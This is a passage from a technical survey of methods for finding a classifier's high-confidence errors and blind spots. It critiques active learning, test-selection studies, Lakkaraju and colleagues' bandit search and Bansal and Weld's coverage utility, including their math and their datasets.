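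Pelleg and Moore, in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, also changed the goal. Their user wants to find a very small number of useful anomalies in a huge data set and decides which anomalies are useful. Some of the useful ones belong to tiny groups of similar cases. If "useful" means "confidently misclassified", this is close to the search for blind spots, so we can't tell whether a method can find blind spots just because it is called "active learning".

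### Rare groups that never get a label

Attenberg and Provost doubted that exploring by clusters would work when the class of interest is extremely rare, because the other inputs are so varied that the method would use up its queries on them. Their web-page filters for advertisers had to catch some categories that make up between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million.

*Why label when you can search?* (2010) compared two active learning methods, uncertainty sampling and a form of query by committee adapted to rare classes, with "guided learning", in which people search for examples of each class instead of labelling the ones a rule selects. The experiments used six text collections, with roughly 20 to 200 ordinary pages for each page of the rare class.

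As the rare class became rarer, the active-learning rules were worse at finding pages that improved the classifier. They mostly picked ordinary pages, and important parts of the rare class never entered the training data. Attenberg and Provost attribute this to the rules' dependence on a poor model, which leads to repeated mistakes. For example, suppose the first labelled pages about weapons all sell hunting rifles. The model may then confidently rate a page about home-made bombs as harmless. Uncertainty sampling won't query that page, so the model never gets the example that would correct it.

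This is how a blind spot can remain after active learning, although the study measured classifiers during training and did not count a finished classifier's confident errors. Guided learning improved accuracy much faster, but the experiment simulated the human searchers by drawing pages at random from those already known to belong to each class. Real people would find the kinds of pages they thought to look for, so the simulation probably overstates how many subgroups they would cover.

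An earlier paper, *Learning on the Border*, reported that active learning can solve the problem of unbalanced classes. The two findings are compatible if the imbalance was moderate in that paper and extreme in the later one. The rare class usually makes up a larger share of the inputs near the boundary than of the whole collection, so querying those inputs evens out the training data. But this only works once the classifier has seen enough of the rare class to put a boundary near it. In practice, Attenberg and Provost's company used both active and guided learning. *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* later supported this combination, finding with simulated users that adding text search to the early sampling supplies examples of a rare class without making the classifier generalise worse.

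### Evidence from software testing

Engineers who test neural networks have produced the most direct evidence on uncertainty rules and confident errors. Their task is nearly the same as the searcher's, but they usually count errors at any confidence and in any class.

Many test selection methods label the most uncertain inputs first. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) found correlations of about 0.4 between uncertainty and misclassification on real data, and about 0.6 when the data also included adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. A ranking with a correlation of 0.4 is useful but can still miss many confident errors. More elaborate uncertainty measures do not necessarily help. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* found that simpler measures based on the class probabilities do as well as DeepGini, a popular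 measure equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested eight test selection methods on ten image classifiers, with a labelling budget of 10% of the test set. On the original images, labelling those with the lowest scores first reached 0.70 on a scale where 1 means finding as many errors as the budget allows, compared with 0.14 for random choice.

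Hu and colleagues then created confident errors. A program altered images by changing the contrast or brightness and adding blur or noise, until the classifier gave a wrong label with a score above 0.95 (0.5 for a data set with 100 classes). They added one of these images for each query in the budget, which made them 10 of every 110 images. Random selection should therefore find about 9% of them, and it did. DeepGini and the lowest-score ranking both found 0% on all ten classifiers.

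That result is almost guaranteed, because a ranking that starts with the lowest scores leaves those above 0.95 until last. Methods that use more information are a fairer test, but they hardly did better. One compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images, and it also found 9%. Another, TestRank, learns from examples whose labels are already known. It averaged 14%, but only because it found 87% on one classifier. On the other nine, it averaged about 6%.

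Hu and colleagues also report an average fall of 39.8% across all methods, but this figure is less reliable because their tables give different starting scores for the same method (0.47 and 0.93 in one case). The main conclusion is unchanged in the journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (2025). Because the errors were artificial, the experiment can't show how common such errors are in ordinary data.

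Hu and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding images that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence. The score for ranking images by lowest confidence first fell from 0.70 to 0.09, which is worse than choosing at random. After retraining on the selected images, 55 of 80 classifiers became less accurate, so uncertain inputs are not always useful for active learning either.

A newer study used a wider range of data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, ranked the whole of each test set and measured how early the errors came. If a set has N inputs and its M errors are at positions $TF_1, \dots, TF_M$ in the ranking, the measure is

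$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + \cdots + TF_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}.$$

Random order scores 50% on average. A perfect ranking scores 1 − M/(2N), which is only 75% if half the inputs are errors. The table shows the scores, in percent, for labelling the lowest-confidence inputs first. The last column shows the scores for DuFP, Li and colleagues' new method. The adversarial sets were half ordinary inputs and half attacked ones.

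| Data | Ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial | DuFP on adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 77.1 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.7 | 87.8 | 50.3 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 (photos) | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| AGNews (news) | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| DBPedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 90.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 84.7 |

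On the three small-image datasets, the confidence ranking was no better than random order once half the inputs were attacks. It still worked on ImageNet-100 and on text. But a score of 85.1 on ImageNet-100 is possible only if fewer than 30% of the images were errors, which means many of the attacks there must have failed and the dataset was a weaker test. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, natural shifts hurt the ranking less than attacks did, but on the clothing images ordinary corruption hurt it nearly as much as attacks.

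DuFP combines two signals: how closely a second class competes with the predicted one, and atypicality, which is high when the input lies far from the training examples of the predicted class, even if no other class comes close. DuFP beat the confidence ranking on all six adversarial sets, though by less than one point on two. The user needs the training data and the network's internal values to compute either signal, and neither is available for a black box.

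## How does searching group by group with a bandit algorithm work?

Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2017 method needs only the inputs, the classifier's labels and its confidence scores, so a user can apply it to a black box. It sorts the pool into groups of similar inputs, then makes more queries in the groups where earlier queries found errors. This helps only if errors clump together and the user's features distinguish the clumps.

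### Sorting the pool into readable groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues call the sorting step descriptive space partitioning (DSP). It starts with candidate patterns from a standard data-mining program, which looks for combinations of feature values that often occur together. Each pattern is a short list of conditions, such as "contains 'predictable' and contains 'ending'", and covers every input that meets all of them, so the user can read what the members of a group have in common.

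Each pattern q gets a weight, and a low weight means a good group. The weight combines five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | Total distance from each covered input to the centre of its own group | added |
| $g_2$ | Total distance from each covered input to the centres of all the other candidate patterns | subtracted |
| $g_3$ | Total gap between each covered input's confidence score and its group's average score | added |
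| $g_4$ | Total gap between each covered input's score and the average scores of all the other patterns | subtracted |
| $g_5$ | Number of conditions in the pattern | added |

The weight is

$$g(q) = (\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_3 g_3 + \lambda_5 g_5) - (\lambda_2 g_2 + \lambda_4 g_4),$$

where the λs set how much each term counts. DSP looks for the patterns with the smallest total weight that together cover the whole pool. The reason for including the scores is that two inputs with similar features and similar scores have probably been through the same reasoning in the classifier, so if one is an error, the other may be too.

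Finding the best set of patterns is a weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always solves it. DSP uses a greedy method instead. At each step it picks the pattern with the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs it covers that no chosen pattern covers yet}}{g(q)}$$

and stops when every input is covered. Suppose the pattern "white" covers 40 photos with a weight of 8, and "white with long ears" covers 12 of them with a weight of 2. The ratios are 5 and 6, so DSP picks "white with long ears" first. "White" then adds only 28 new photos, and its ratio falls to 3.5. A photo that ends up under several chosen patterns goes to the group with the nearest centre.

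### Does the ln N guarantee hold?

For weighted set cover, the greedy method finds a solution whose total weight is at most about ln N times the minimum, where N is the number of inputs, or about seven times the minimum for 1,000 inputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues claim this guarantee for DSP.

The guarantee requires positive weights, but DSP subtracts two of the terms in each weight, and those terms are large. Suppose one of 500 candidate patterns covers 20 inputs. If each input is 0.5 from its own centre and 1 from every other centre, then $g_1$ is 10 and $g_2$ is 9,980. If we ignore the other terms, the pattern's weight is negative unless $\lambda_2$ is less than about a thousandth of $\lambda_1$.

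The tuning makes negative weights more likely. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the test inputs that the classifier had assigned to the critical class and chose the λs that minimised the objective. Raising $\lambda_2$ or $\lambda_4$ always lowers the objective, so without a limit on the λs, this procedure favours the settings that break the guarantee.

Negative weights also make the greedy rule choose badly. Suppose two patterns each cover ten new inputs, one with a weight of 2 and the other with a weight of −2. The second is better because the aim is a small total weight, but the rule picks the first because its ratio is 5 and the second's is −5. Among patterns with a weight of −2, the rule ranks one that covers a single new input (ratio −0.5) above one that covers ten (ratio −5), and one that covers nothing new (ratio 0) above both.

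The factor ln N is also meaningless when weights can be negative. If the smallest possible total is −100 and ln N is about 7, the bound is −700, which no set of patterns can reach. Adding a constant to every weight could make them all positive, but it would also penalize each extra pattern, so the guarantee would apply to a different objective. The ln N claim therefore holds only if the chosen λs keep every weight positive, and the paper doesn't show that they do.

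This is a flaw in the theory more than in the search. Even a perfect solution to the set cover problem would not guarantee that the errors fall in a few groups, because the objective doesn't use the true labels. Only an experiment can show whether they do.

### Choosing a group

The next step treats choosing which group to query as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler deciding which of several slot machines (the "arms") to play next without knowing their payouts. Here each group is a machine, and the payout is the utility of a query. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their algorithm Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, or UUB.

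UUB first draws one input from every group. For each later query, it computes an index for every group and draws a random input from the group with the highest index. The oracle labels that input, which then leaves the pool. The index of group i after t queries is

$$\bar{u}_t(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \sum_k W_t(k)}{W_t(i)}}, \qquad \bar{u}_t(i) = \frac{1}{W_t(i)} \sum_{j:\,A_j = i} w_{j,t}\, u(x(j)),$$

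where $A_j$ is the group used for query j, $w_{j,t}$ is the weight that its result still has, and $W_t(i)$ is the sum of these weights for group i. The average utility $\bar{u}$ favours groups that have done well so far. The square root is a bonus for groups with few draws, whose average might be low only through bad luck.

If every weight is 1, this is the standard UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm. Its bonus is large when the budget is small. After 50 queries, a group with five draws has a bonus of 1.25, which exceeds the difference of 1 between finding an error and not finding one at the same cost. UCB therefore keeps visiting poor groups for a long time.

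UUB differs from UCB in its weights. If group i started with $n_i$ inputs, and $D_i(t)$ of them have been drawn by query t, the result of query j has the weight

$$w_{j,t} = \frac{n_i - D_i(t)}{n_i - D_i(j)}.$$

The weight of the result from query j is the number of inputs left now divided by the number left just after that query. The paper's formula gives this ratio, but its prose has it upside down. In a group of ten, nine inputs are left after the first draw and five after the fifth, so after five draws the first result has a weight of 5/9. The five weights are then 5/9, 5/8, 5/7, 5/6 and 1, which add up to about 3.7. They don't change when UUB draws from other groups.

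The discount has little effect in a large group. After five draws from a group of 200, the first result still has a weight of 195/199, or about 0.98. Once a group has no items left, the formula gives 0/0 for the last result, so the user has to exclude empty groups, which the printed algorithm does not do.

### What does the discount correct?

Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that UCB is unsuitable because it assumes fixed reward distributions, whereas each draw changes the share of errors left in the group. Any single draw does change that share. If a group of ten contains four errors, drawing one of them lowers the share from 4/10 to 3/9, and drawing a correct prediction raises it to 4/9.

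But these changes cancel out on average:

$$0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{9} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 0.4.$$

The chance that a random draw from a group is an error equals the group's error rate, so drawing at random doesn't change the expected error rate of the remaining inputs. A discount therefore has no downward trend to track.

The order of the results also doesn't matter. If two of the first five draws were errors, two of the group's four errors remain among its five unchecked inputs, in whatever order the results came. But UUB's weighted average, which counts an error as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, is 0.32 if the errors came first and 0.49 if they came last. The plain average is 0.40 in either order. If the user initially considered every number of errors from zero to ten equally likely, the correct probability that the next draw is an error is 3/7, or 0.43, in either order.

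Discounting comes from a different problem. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied payouts that change abruptly at unknown times, even on machines nobody is playing. Their examples include radio channels that become busy and news stories that visitors lose interest in. Old results can be badly out of date in these settings, so discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a fixed factor β at each step. In a fixed pool of photos, however, a group changes only when somebody draws from it.

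Discounting also throws away information. This is clearest for sliding-window UCB, which ignores all results older than some limit. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length achieves the slowest possible growth of losses over time, even when the payouts change at most once. A window short enough to exclude misleading results also discards useful ones. With random draws from a fixed pool, old results are not misleading, so discarding them only loses information.

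One part of UUB's discount is easier to defend. By giving five draws a total weight of 3.7, it treats the group's average as less certain than UCB does. At first this looks wrong, since sampling without replacement makes an estimate more precise. By the bound in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013), five draws from a group of ten say about as much about the whole group's average as eight draws with replacement. But the user has already checked those five and wants to predict the other five. The difference between the two halves has a variance of

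$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2.5},$$

where σ² is the variance of the labels within the group. For this purpose, the five draws are worth only 2.5 independent ones, so a total weight below five is reasonable.

It is less clear that this uncertainty justifies a bonus. A bonus makes sense when a few extra draws could reveal a group worth querying many more times. After nine draws from a group of ten, only one input remains, so drawing it can't lead to further queries in that group. Yet UUB's total weight for the group has fallen to 2.8, so with the same numerator as before, its bonus is 1.66, compared with 0.93 for UCB.

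In practice, the discount mainly makes UUB keep drawing from groups it has almost used up. These are usually the groups where it found many errors, so this may well help, since plain UCB explores so much. That would explain an advantage over UCB even if the rewards did not change.

The discount would be better justified if the user drew the most suspicious inputs in each group first, because the error rate would then actually fall. Bansal and Weld did something similar when they tested UUB. They used it to choose the group, then picked the input with the highest expected reward within that group, and found that this worked best for their own utility.

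### The four datasets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with two classes. They split three of them into training and test halves and planted a bias in the training half.

- The sentiment data consist of 10,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The training half lacks some subgroups of negative sentences, and "positive" is the critical class.
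- The subjectivity data consist of 10,000 sentences about films, labelled subjective or objective. The bias was planted in the same way, and "objective" is the critical class.
- The Amazon data consist of 50,000 reviews. The classifier learned from reviews of electronics and then labelled reviews of books, with "positive" as the critical class.
- The image data consist of 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. The training half contains only black dogs and only cats that are not black, and "cat" is the critical class.

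As before, τ was 0.65, γ was 0.2 and the budget was 20% of the pool. For text, the features were the words in each sentence or review. For photos, each feature recorded whether the photo contained a given superpixel, a small patch of similar pixels.

The choice of critical class determines whether a search can find the planted errors. If "cat" is the critical class, white dogs left out of the training data end up in the pool, but black cats left out of it probably don't, because the classifier calls them dogs.

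Later papers changed both the missing group and the critical class. Bansal and Weld rebuilt the datasets in 2018 because the originals had not been released. For the text, they trained a decision tree, chose a leaf where most sentences were outside the critical class, and removed all of its sentences from the training data. For the photos, they asked crowd workers to rate how black each animal was from 1 to 5 and removed the cats rated 5. They made "dog" the critical class, which puts the missing black cats in the pool.

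Maurer and Bennette used these files in the same year but described the missing groups (objective sentences, negative sentences and black cats) as part of the critical class. They search for errors "belonging to a critical class", which could mean the true class or the predicted class. If it means the predicted class, the planted errors are outside the pool in all three datasets. They may simply have described the files wrongly.

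*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* uses training photos with no black cats. Its pool contains only photos that the classifier labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65, so it excludes black cats mistaken for dogs. Its new search method mostly found dogs with light fur or on a light background. These errors are a side effect of the bias in the training photos, since a classifier trained without black cats can learn to treat light colours as a sign of a cat.

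In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) reduced the number of objective sentences in the training data and searched among the sentences labelled subjective, which brings the planted errors back into the pool.

| Dataset and version | Missing or reduced in training | Critical class | Planted errors in the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
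| Photos, Lakkaraju and colleagues | Dogs that are not black; black cats | Cat | Yes, the dogs |
| Photos, Bansal and Weld | Black cats | Dog | Yes |
| Photos, Maurer and Bennette | Black cats | Cat | No, if the pool goes by predicted class |
| Photos, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances* | Black cats | Cat | No |
| Subjectivity, Lakkaraju and colleagues | Subgroups, probably of subjective sentences | Objective | Probably |
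| Subjectivity, Bansal and Weld | A mostly subjective group | Objective | Yes, mostly |
| Subjectivity, Maurer and Bennette | A mostly objective group | Objective | No, if the pool goes by predicted class |
| Subjectivity, Bennette and colleagues | Objective sentences | Subjective | Yes |

Results on "the cats and dogs data" are therefore not directly comparable across these papers. In versions with the planted errors outside the pool, a search can still find other errors, but there is less reason to expect large blind spots among them.

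### Did the groups collect the errors?

To measure how well DSP had concentrated the errors, Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy:

$$-\sum_{p} \frac{U_p}{U} \log_2 \frac{U_p}{U},$$

where $U_p$ is the number of high-confidence errors in group p and U is their total number. A lower value means that fewer groups contain most of the errors. They compared DSP with random groups of the same number and sizes and found that DSP's entropy was about 32–37% lower on all four datasets. For scale, errors spread evenly over eight groups have an entropy of 3 bits, and a reduction of a third gives 2 bits, the same as errors spread evenly over four groups.

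DSP also had lower entropy than three versions of k-means, a standard method that groups inputs around k centres. One version used only the features, one used only the confidence scores, and one grouped by score and then by features. This comparison is less informative if the methods produced different numbers of groups, because a single group containing the whole pool has zero entropy but is useless for a search.

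The confidence scores alone could explain part of DSP's concentration of errors. Predictions at 0.70 should be wrong more often than predictions at 0.95, so any grouping that separates low scores from high ones will concentrate the errors somewhat. The scores are unlikely to explain all of it, because k-means on the scores alone had much higher entropy than DSP.

### Did the bandit find them?

Lakkaraju and colleagues then gave several bandit algorithms the same DSP groups and compared their cumulative regret. An algorithm's cumulative regret is the total utility of an ideal policy, which always draws from the group with the highest expected utility, minus the algorithm's own total utility. They averaged UUB's results over 100 runs.

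With decision trees as the classifiers, UUB had the lowest regret on the photos, the sentiment data and the subjectivity data. It beat random choice, a greedy rule, plain UCB, sliding-window UCB and a version of UCB designed for slow changes. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with β = 0.5 did slightly better than UUB.

This comparison used β values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which are very low. However many queries the user has made, all past results together have a weight of at most 2 when β is 0.5, and at most 5 when it is 0.8. Garivier and Moulines' bound on the number of bad choices includes a term that grows with T(1 − β), where T is the number of queries, so for long searches the bound is useful only when β is close to 1. At β = 1, the algorithm is the same as UCB. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested no values between 0.8 and 1, where discounted UCB might have been a stronger competitor.

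The low factor also makes the Amazon result surprising. At β = 0.5, a group's bonus doubles for every two queries made elsewhere. With at least five groups, the bonus in the printed formula always outweighs the differences in utility, so the algorithm queries the groups in turn, regardless of what it has found. If the code followed the formula, taking turns did slightly better on Amazon, the only dataset without a planted bias, than using UUB to learn which groups were rich in errors.

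The last comparison tested DSP and UUB together against random sampling, most-uncertain search and two outlier methods. The outlier methods pick the inputs farthest from the training data, either by average distance to all the training examples or by distance to the nearest one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues report that their method had the lowest regret on all four datasets. They also show one result for each of four other types of classifier: logistic regression on the photos, random forests on the subjectivity data, support vector machines on the sentiment data and a neural network with five hidden layers on the Amazon reviews.

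The outlier methods did worse even though they could use the training data, which a user of a black-box classifier doesn't have. This is plausible because an unusual input isn't necessarily misclassified. For example, a classifier may correctly label a photo of a hairless cat even if the photo looks unlike every training photo.

The result for most-uncertain search is less reliable. The decision trees may have weakened this search, because a tree gives the same score to every input that reaches the same end point, which leaves many ties and little basis for choosing which input to check first. When *Harnessing Adversarial Distances* used larger neural networks and corrected their confidence scores, most-uncertain search found more errors than the bandit.

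That later comparison was not a fair test of the full 2017 method, though. It used Bansal and Weld's code, which forms the groups with k-means instead of DSP, and allowed only 50 queries in each pool of 2,000 inputs. This is 2.5% of the pool, compared with 20% in 2017, and a bandit needs some of those queries to try every group once. Together, the two results suggest that the bandit's advantage depends on the classifier, the groups and the number of queries allowed.

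Lakkaraju and colleagues also looked at how UUB had explored three of the photo groups, which they identified from the superpixels as white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. UUB drew less often from the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training, than from the two groups of dogs. It drew heavily from the chihuahuas at first and stopped when it had checked them all. This is how the method should behave, but it is one example. Bansal and Weld also complain that such a search returns many nearly identical errors.

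### Is regret a good score?

Bansal and Weld object to cumulative regret because every method reaches the same value once it has queried the whole pool. Suppose there are two groups of ten examples, one with eight errors and the other with two, and all queries cost the same. After ten queries, the ideal policy has found about eight errors and random choice has found five on average, so its regret is about three. After 20 queries, both have found all ten errors and the regret is zero.

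This is correct but only slightly weakens the 2017 results, which used a budget of 20%. At that budget, the methods can still differ a great deal. If all of them are compared with the same ideal total, the method with the lowest regret also has the highest utility.

A more serious weakness is that regret doesn't show how many errors a search found. If 5% of the inputs in every group are errors, every bandit algorithm has an expected regret of zero, even though it finds only one error per 20 queries on average. A user deciding whether to pay for a search needs to know how many errors it found and how many random sampling would have found with the same budget.

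The ideal policy is also harder to define for a pool than for the problem that Garivier and Moulines studied, where payouts change regardless of what the player does. In a pool, what remains in each group depends on the search's earlier queries. If one calculates the ideal choice at each step from what the tested search has left, the methods no longer tie at the end. In the example above, a search that empties the poor group first would have a regret of 0.6 for each of its first ten queries, a total of 6 that later queries could not reduce.

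### What planted biases and small models leave open

Planted biases make clumps of errors very likely. In Bansal and Weld's reconstruction of the text datasets, the clumps also suit DSP, because each end group of a decision tree consists of the sentences that meet a list of conditions on their words, and DSP describes its groups the same way. If the original 2017 datasets were made in a similar way, their blind spots had exactly the form DSP could express, which real blind spots may not have.

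Sarcastic film reviews are a likely example. A classifier may confidently label them positive, but they share few words that don't also appear in sincere praise. DSP would scatter them over many groups, so finding one would not lead UUB to the others. The Amazon reviews come closest to testing this kind of natural error, and UUB did not beat discounted UCB on them.

The classifiers were small even for their time. Most of the 2017 results come from decision trees. The later comparisons used convolutional networks with up to eight convolutional layers or support vector machines with ten features or fewer. None of these experiments used a large pretrained model. Such a model may handle unusual words and colours well, and its confident errors may have causes that word lists and superpixels don't capture. A user could group the inputs by features from another pretrained model, but would lose the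 readable descriptions that DSP provides.

The experiments also assumed that the oracle is always right, since its answers came from the datasets' own labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several crowd workers about the same input to reduce mistakes. With three workers per input, a budget of 300 answers would cover only 100 queries. If DSP had produced 40 groups, UUB would use 40 of those queries on its first pass, before using any answers to choose a group.

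## Should a second, similar error count for less than the first?

A utility function that counts errors gives the twentieth misclassified white dog the same value as the first. Bansal and Weld objected to this in 2018 on three grounds. The user learns little from an error that closely resembles earlier ones, while a new kind of error reveals another blind spot. Five errors from one corner of a blind spot show less of how far it extends than five spread across it. Counting also ignores how common the inputs are, so an error on a very odd photo is worth as much as one on a photo that resembles hundreds of others.

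The bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues tends to find near-duplicates because it returns to groups where it has already found errors. Bansal and Weld applied an ideal bandit, which always draws from the group with the highest proportion of errors, to the cat and dog photos. With "dog" as the critical class, most of the first five errors it found were tabby cats near a cage.

Whether a similar error should count for less depends on how the errors will be used. Bansal and Weld assume a user who wants to understand the classifier's limitations, and that user learns little from a fifth misclassified tabby. A company that just wants to correct as many wrong labels as possible has no reason to value the fifth error less than the first.

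### The coverage utility

In Bansal and Weld's replacement, each error the user finds "covers" the inputs that resemble it. Let S be the set of errors among the queried inputs Q, let $c_x$ be the confidence score of input x, and let sim(x, q) be the similarity of x and q, from 0 to 1. The utility is

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x \in \text{pool}} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\, \text{sim}(x, q),$$

or zero if the user has found no errors. Only the most similar error counts towards the coverage of x. A query that confirms a prediction adds nothing.

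Suppose the pool contains four photos of white animals and four of animals in costumes, all labelled "cat" with a confidence of 0.9. Each photo has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to the others in its group and 0.1 to those in the other group. If the first error is a white dog, it is worth

$$0.9 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1) = 3.69.$$

A second white dog only improves the coverage of its own photo, from 0.9 to 1, so it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A dog in a costume improves the coverage of its own photo from 0.1 to 1 and that of three others from 0.1 to 0.9, so it adds

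$$0.9 \times (0.9 + 3 \times 0.8) = 2.97.$$

Once the user has found one white dog, another white animal is a better query than an animal in a costume only if it is more than 33 times as likely to be an error. Even if the user were certain that the next white animal was a dog, a costume photo with a 4% chance of being an error would have a higher expected utility (0.12 against 0.09).

These numbers depend heavily on how quickly similarity falls with distance. Bansal and Weld used

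$$\text{sim}(x, q) = e^{-d(x,q)/\sigma},$$

where d is the distance between the two inputs' features and σ sets how far an error's coverage reaches. If σ were a tenth as large in the example, the similarity within a group would be 0.35 and the similarity between groups almost zero. A second white dog would then be worth 0.59 and a dog in a costume 1.84, so the similar error would count for about a third as much as the different one, instead of 3%.

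With a very small σ, each error covers only itself, and the utility is the sum of the errors' confidence scores, which is close to counting them. With a very large σ, the first error covers the whole pool and later ones are worth almost nothing. Before choosing σ, the user therefore has to decide how much a second, similar error should count. Bansal and Weld don't report the value they used.

### Problems with rewarding coverage

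An input adds to the utility whether or not the classifier got it wrong. Suppose one misclassified white dog is among 100 white cats that the classifier labelled correctly, and another is among three other misclassified white dogs. With the same confidence and within-group similarity as before, and ignoring all other photos, finding the first dog adds 81.9 to the utility and finding the second adds 3.33. This follows from the complaint about common inputs, since future photos will often resemble the large group. But most of those photos will show cats, which the classifier will label correctly.

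The same weighting undervalues errors that are rare and very harmful. A scan of an unusual tumour resembles few other scans in the pool, so finding that the classifier missed it adds little coverage, even though a hospital might care about that error more than any other.

The utility also assigns little value to confirming a blind spot. At a confidence of 0.9, one misclassified white dog may be bad luck. Three errors in three queries would be much stronger evidence, since the probability would be only 0.001 if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Yet in the example, the second and third white dogs add just 0.09 each. Checking where a blind spot ends is assigned even less value, because correct predictions just outside it add nothing. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that such predictions could help define its boundary.

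*ProbeLLM* (2026) presents a method for finding the weaknesses of language models. It defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. The method aims to find varied failure modes together with the cases that support them, so a single failure of each kind would not be enough. The paper says this objective is hard to optimise directly and uses it to guide the design of the search.

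Another option is to reduce the value of repeated errors more gently. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* divides the targets into classes and, by default, values m targets found in the same class at log(m + 1). The first target found in a class is then worth 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, which leaves some incentive to confirm a pattern. However, the oracle has to say which class each target belongs to, and a user looking for unfamiliar kinds of error can't list the classes in advance.

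Software testers face a similar choice when they compare methods. *DeepGD* (2023) groups similar wrong predictions and counts each group as one fault, so finding another error from the same group does not increase the count. Its method looks for test inputs that have uncertain predictions and differ from each other. The number of faults depends on how the researchers group the errors, just as coverage depends on σ.

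### Greedy choice when the errors are known

The coverage utility has diminishing returns: a new input adds at most as much to a larger set of queries as it does to a smaller set contained in it. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. For any sets A ⊂ B and any input s outside B,

$$U(A \cup \{s\}) - U(A) \ \ge\ U(B \cup \{s\}) - U(B).$$

To see why this holds, suppose s is an error. It raises the coverage of input x by

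$$\max\Big(0,\ \text{sim}(x, s) - \max_{q \in S}\text{sim}(x, q)\Big).$$

The second similarity never decreases as the user finds more errors, so the improvement never increases. If s is a correct prediction, it adds nothing to either set.

Bansal and Weld show, by relating the problem to set cover, that finding the best set of B queries is intractable even for someone who knows every label. But that person can use a greedy method, which at each step picks the error that adds the most coverage. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, cite a 1978 proof that the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible utility. The proof requires a submodular utility that starts at zero and never falls as the set grows, and coverage meets these conditions.

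The greedy method can still miss the best set. Suppose a pool has six photos, three of which are errors, and an error covers each photo either completely or not at all. One error, in the middle of the pool, covers four photos. The other two, at opposite ends, cover three photos each. With two queries, the best choice is the two end errors, which together cover all six photos. The greedy method takes the middle error first and then one of the end errors, which adds only one photo, for a total of five.

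Bansal and Weld use this informed greedy method as a benchmark, calling it a "tractable upper bound". The best set can be worth up to 1.58 times as much as the greedy one, so the benchmark isn't strictly an upper bound. In the example, a lucky user who knew none of the labels could beat it by six to five. It is still useful because it shows roughly how much coverage was available.

### Why the guarantee fails during a search

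A real user doesn't know which inputs are errors, so they have to choose which inputs to label by expected gain. Golovin and Krause extend diminishing returns to this situation. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from any given input never rises as the user sees more labels. If expected gains are also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the best policy's expected utility.

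The coverage utility meets this condition when errors are independent. Golovin and Krause prove this for a general class of problems, using the example of sensors that may each fail when installed. A failed sensor covers no area, just as a correct prediction covers no inputs.

When errors clump, finding one raises the probability of others nearby, and this can outweigh the loss of new coverage. Suppose the similarity within each group of four is 0.5 instead of 0.9, with the confidence scores and the similarity between groups unchanged. Each group has a 0.1 probability of being all errors and is otherwise all correct. Before the search, the expected gain from any photo is

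$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.1) = 0.261.$$

If the user finds a white dog, the other three white animals are certain to be errors. Labeling any one of them would raise the coverage of its photo from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected gain rises from 0.261 to 0.45, so the problem is not adaptive submodular and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

Near-duplicates are less of a problem here. With the original similarity of 0.9, the expected gain from a second white animal falls from 0.369 to 0.09 after the first error, even though the probability that it is an error rises from 0.1 to 1. Under simple counting, the expected gain would rise from 0.1 to 1. The coverage utility can therefore bring a problem closer to adaptive submodularity, but doesn't guarantee it.

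Bansal and Weld acknowledge that their search has no worst-case guarantee because any query might yield nothing. That rules out a guarantee for every run, but not by itself an average-case guarantee, which Golovin and Krause's example has even though its sensors can fail. Bansal and Weld's search lacks an average-case guarantee because the errors are related, and a search for blind spots depends on those relations.

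The user would also need accurate probabilities. Golovin and Krause show that if the user always picks an input with at least half the highest expected gain, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%. This lower guarantee still assumes adaptive submodularity. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) defines a ratio from 0 to 1 that measures how close a problem comes to adaptive submodularity, and uses it to derive a guarantee for greedy policies. But to calculate the ratio, a user would have to know how the errors depend on one another.

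### The Greedy-conf search

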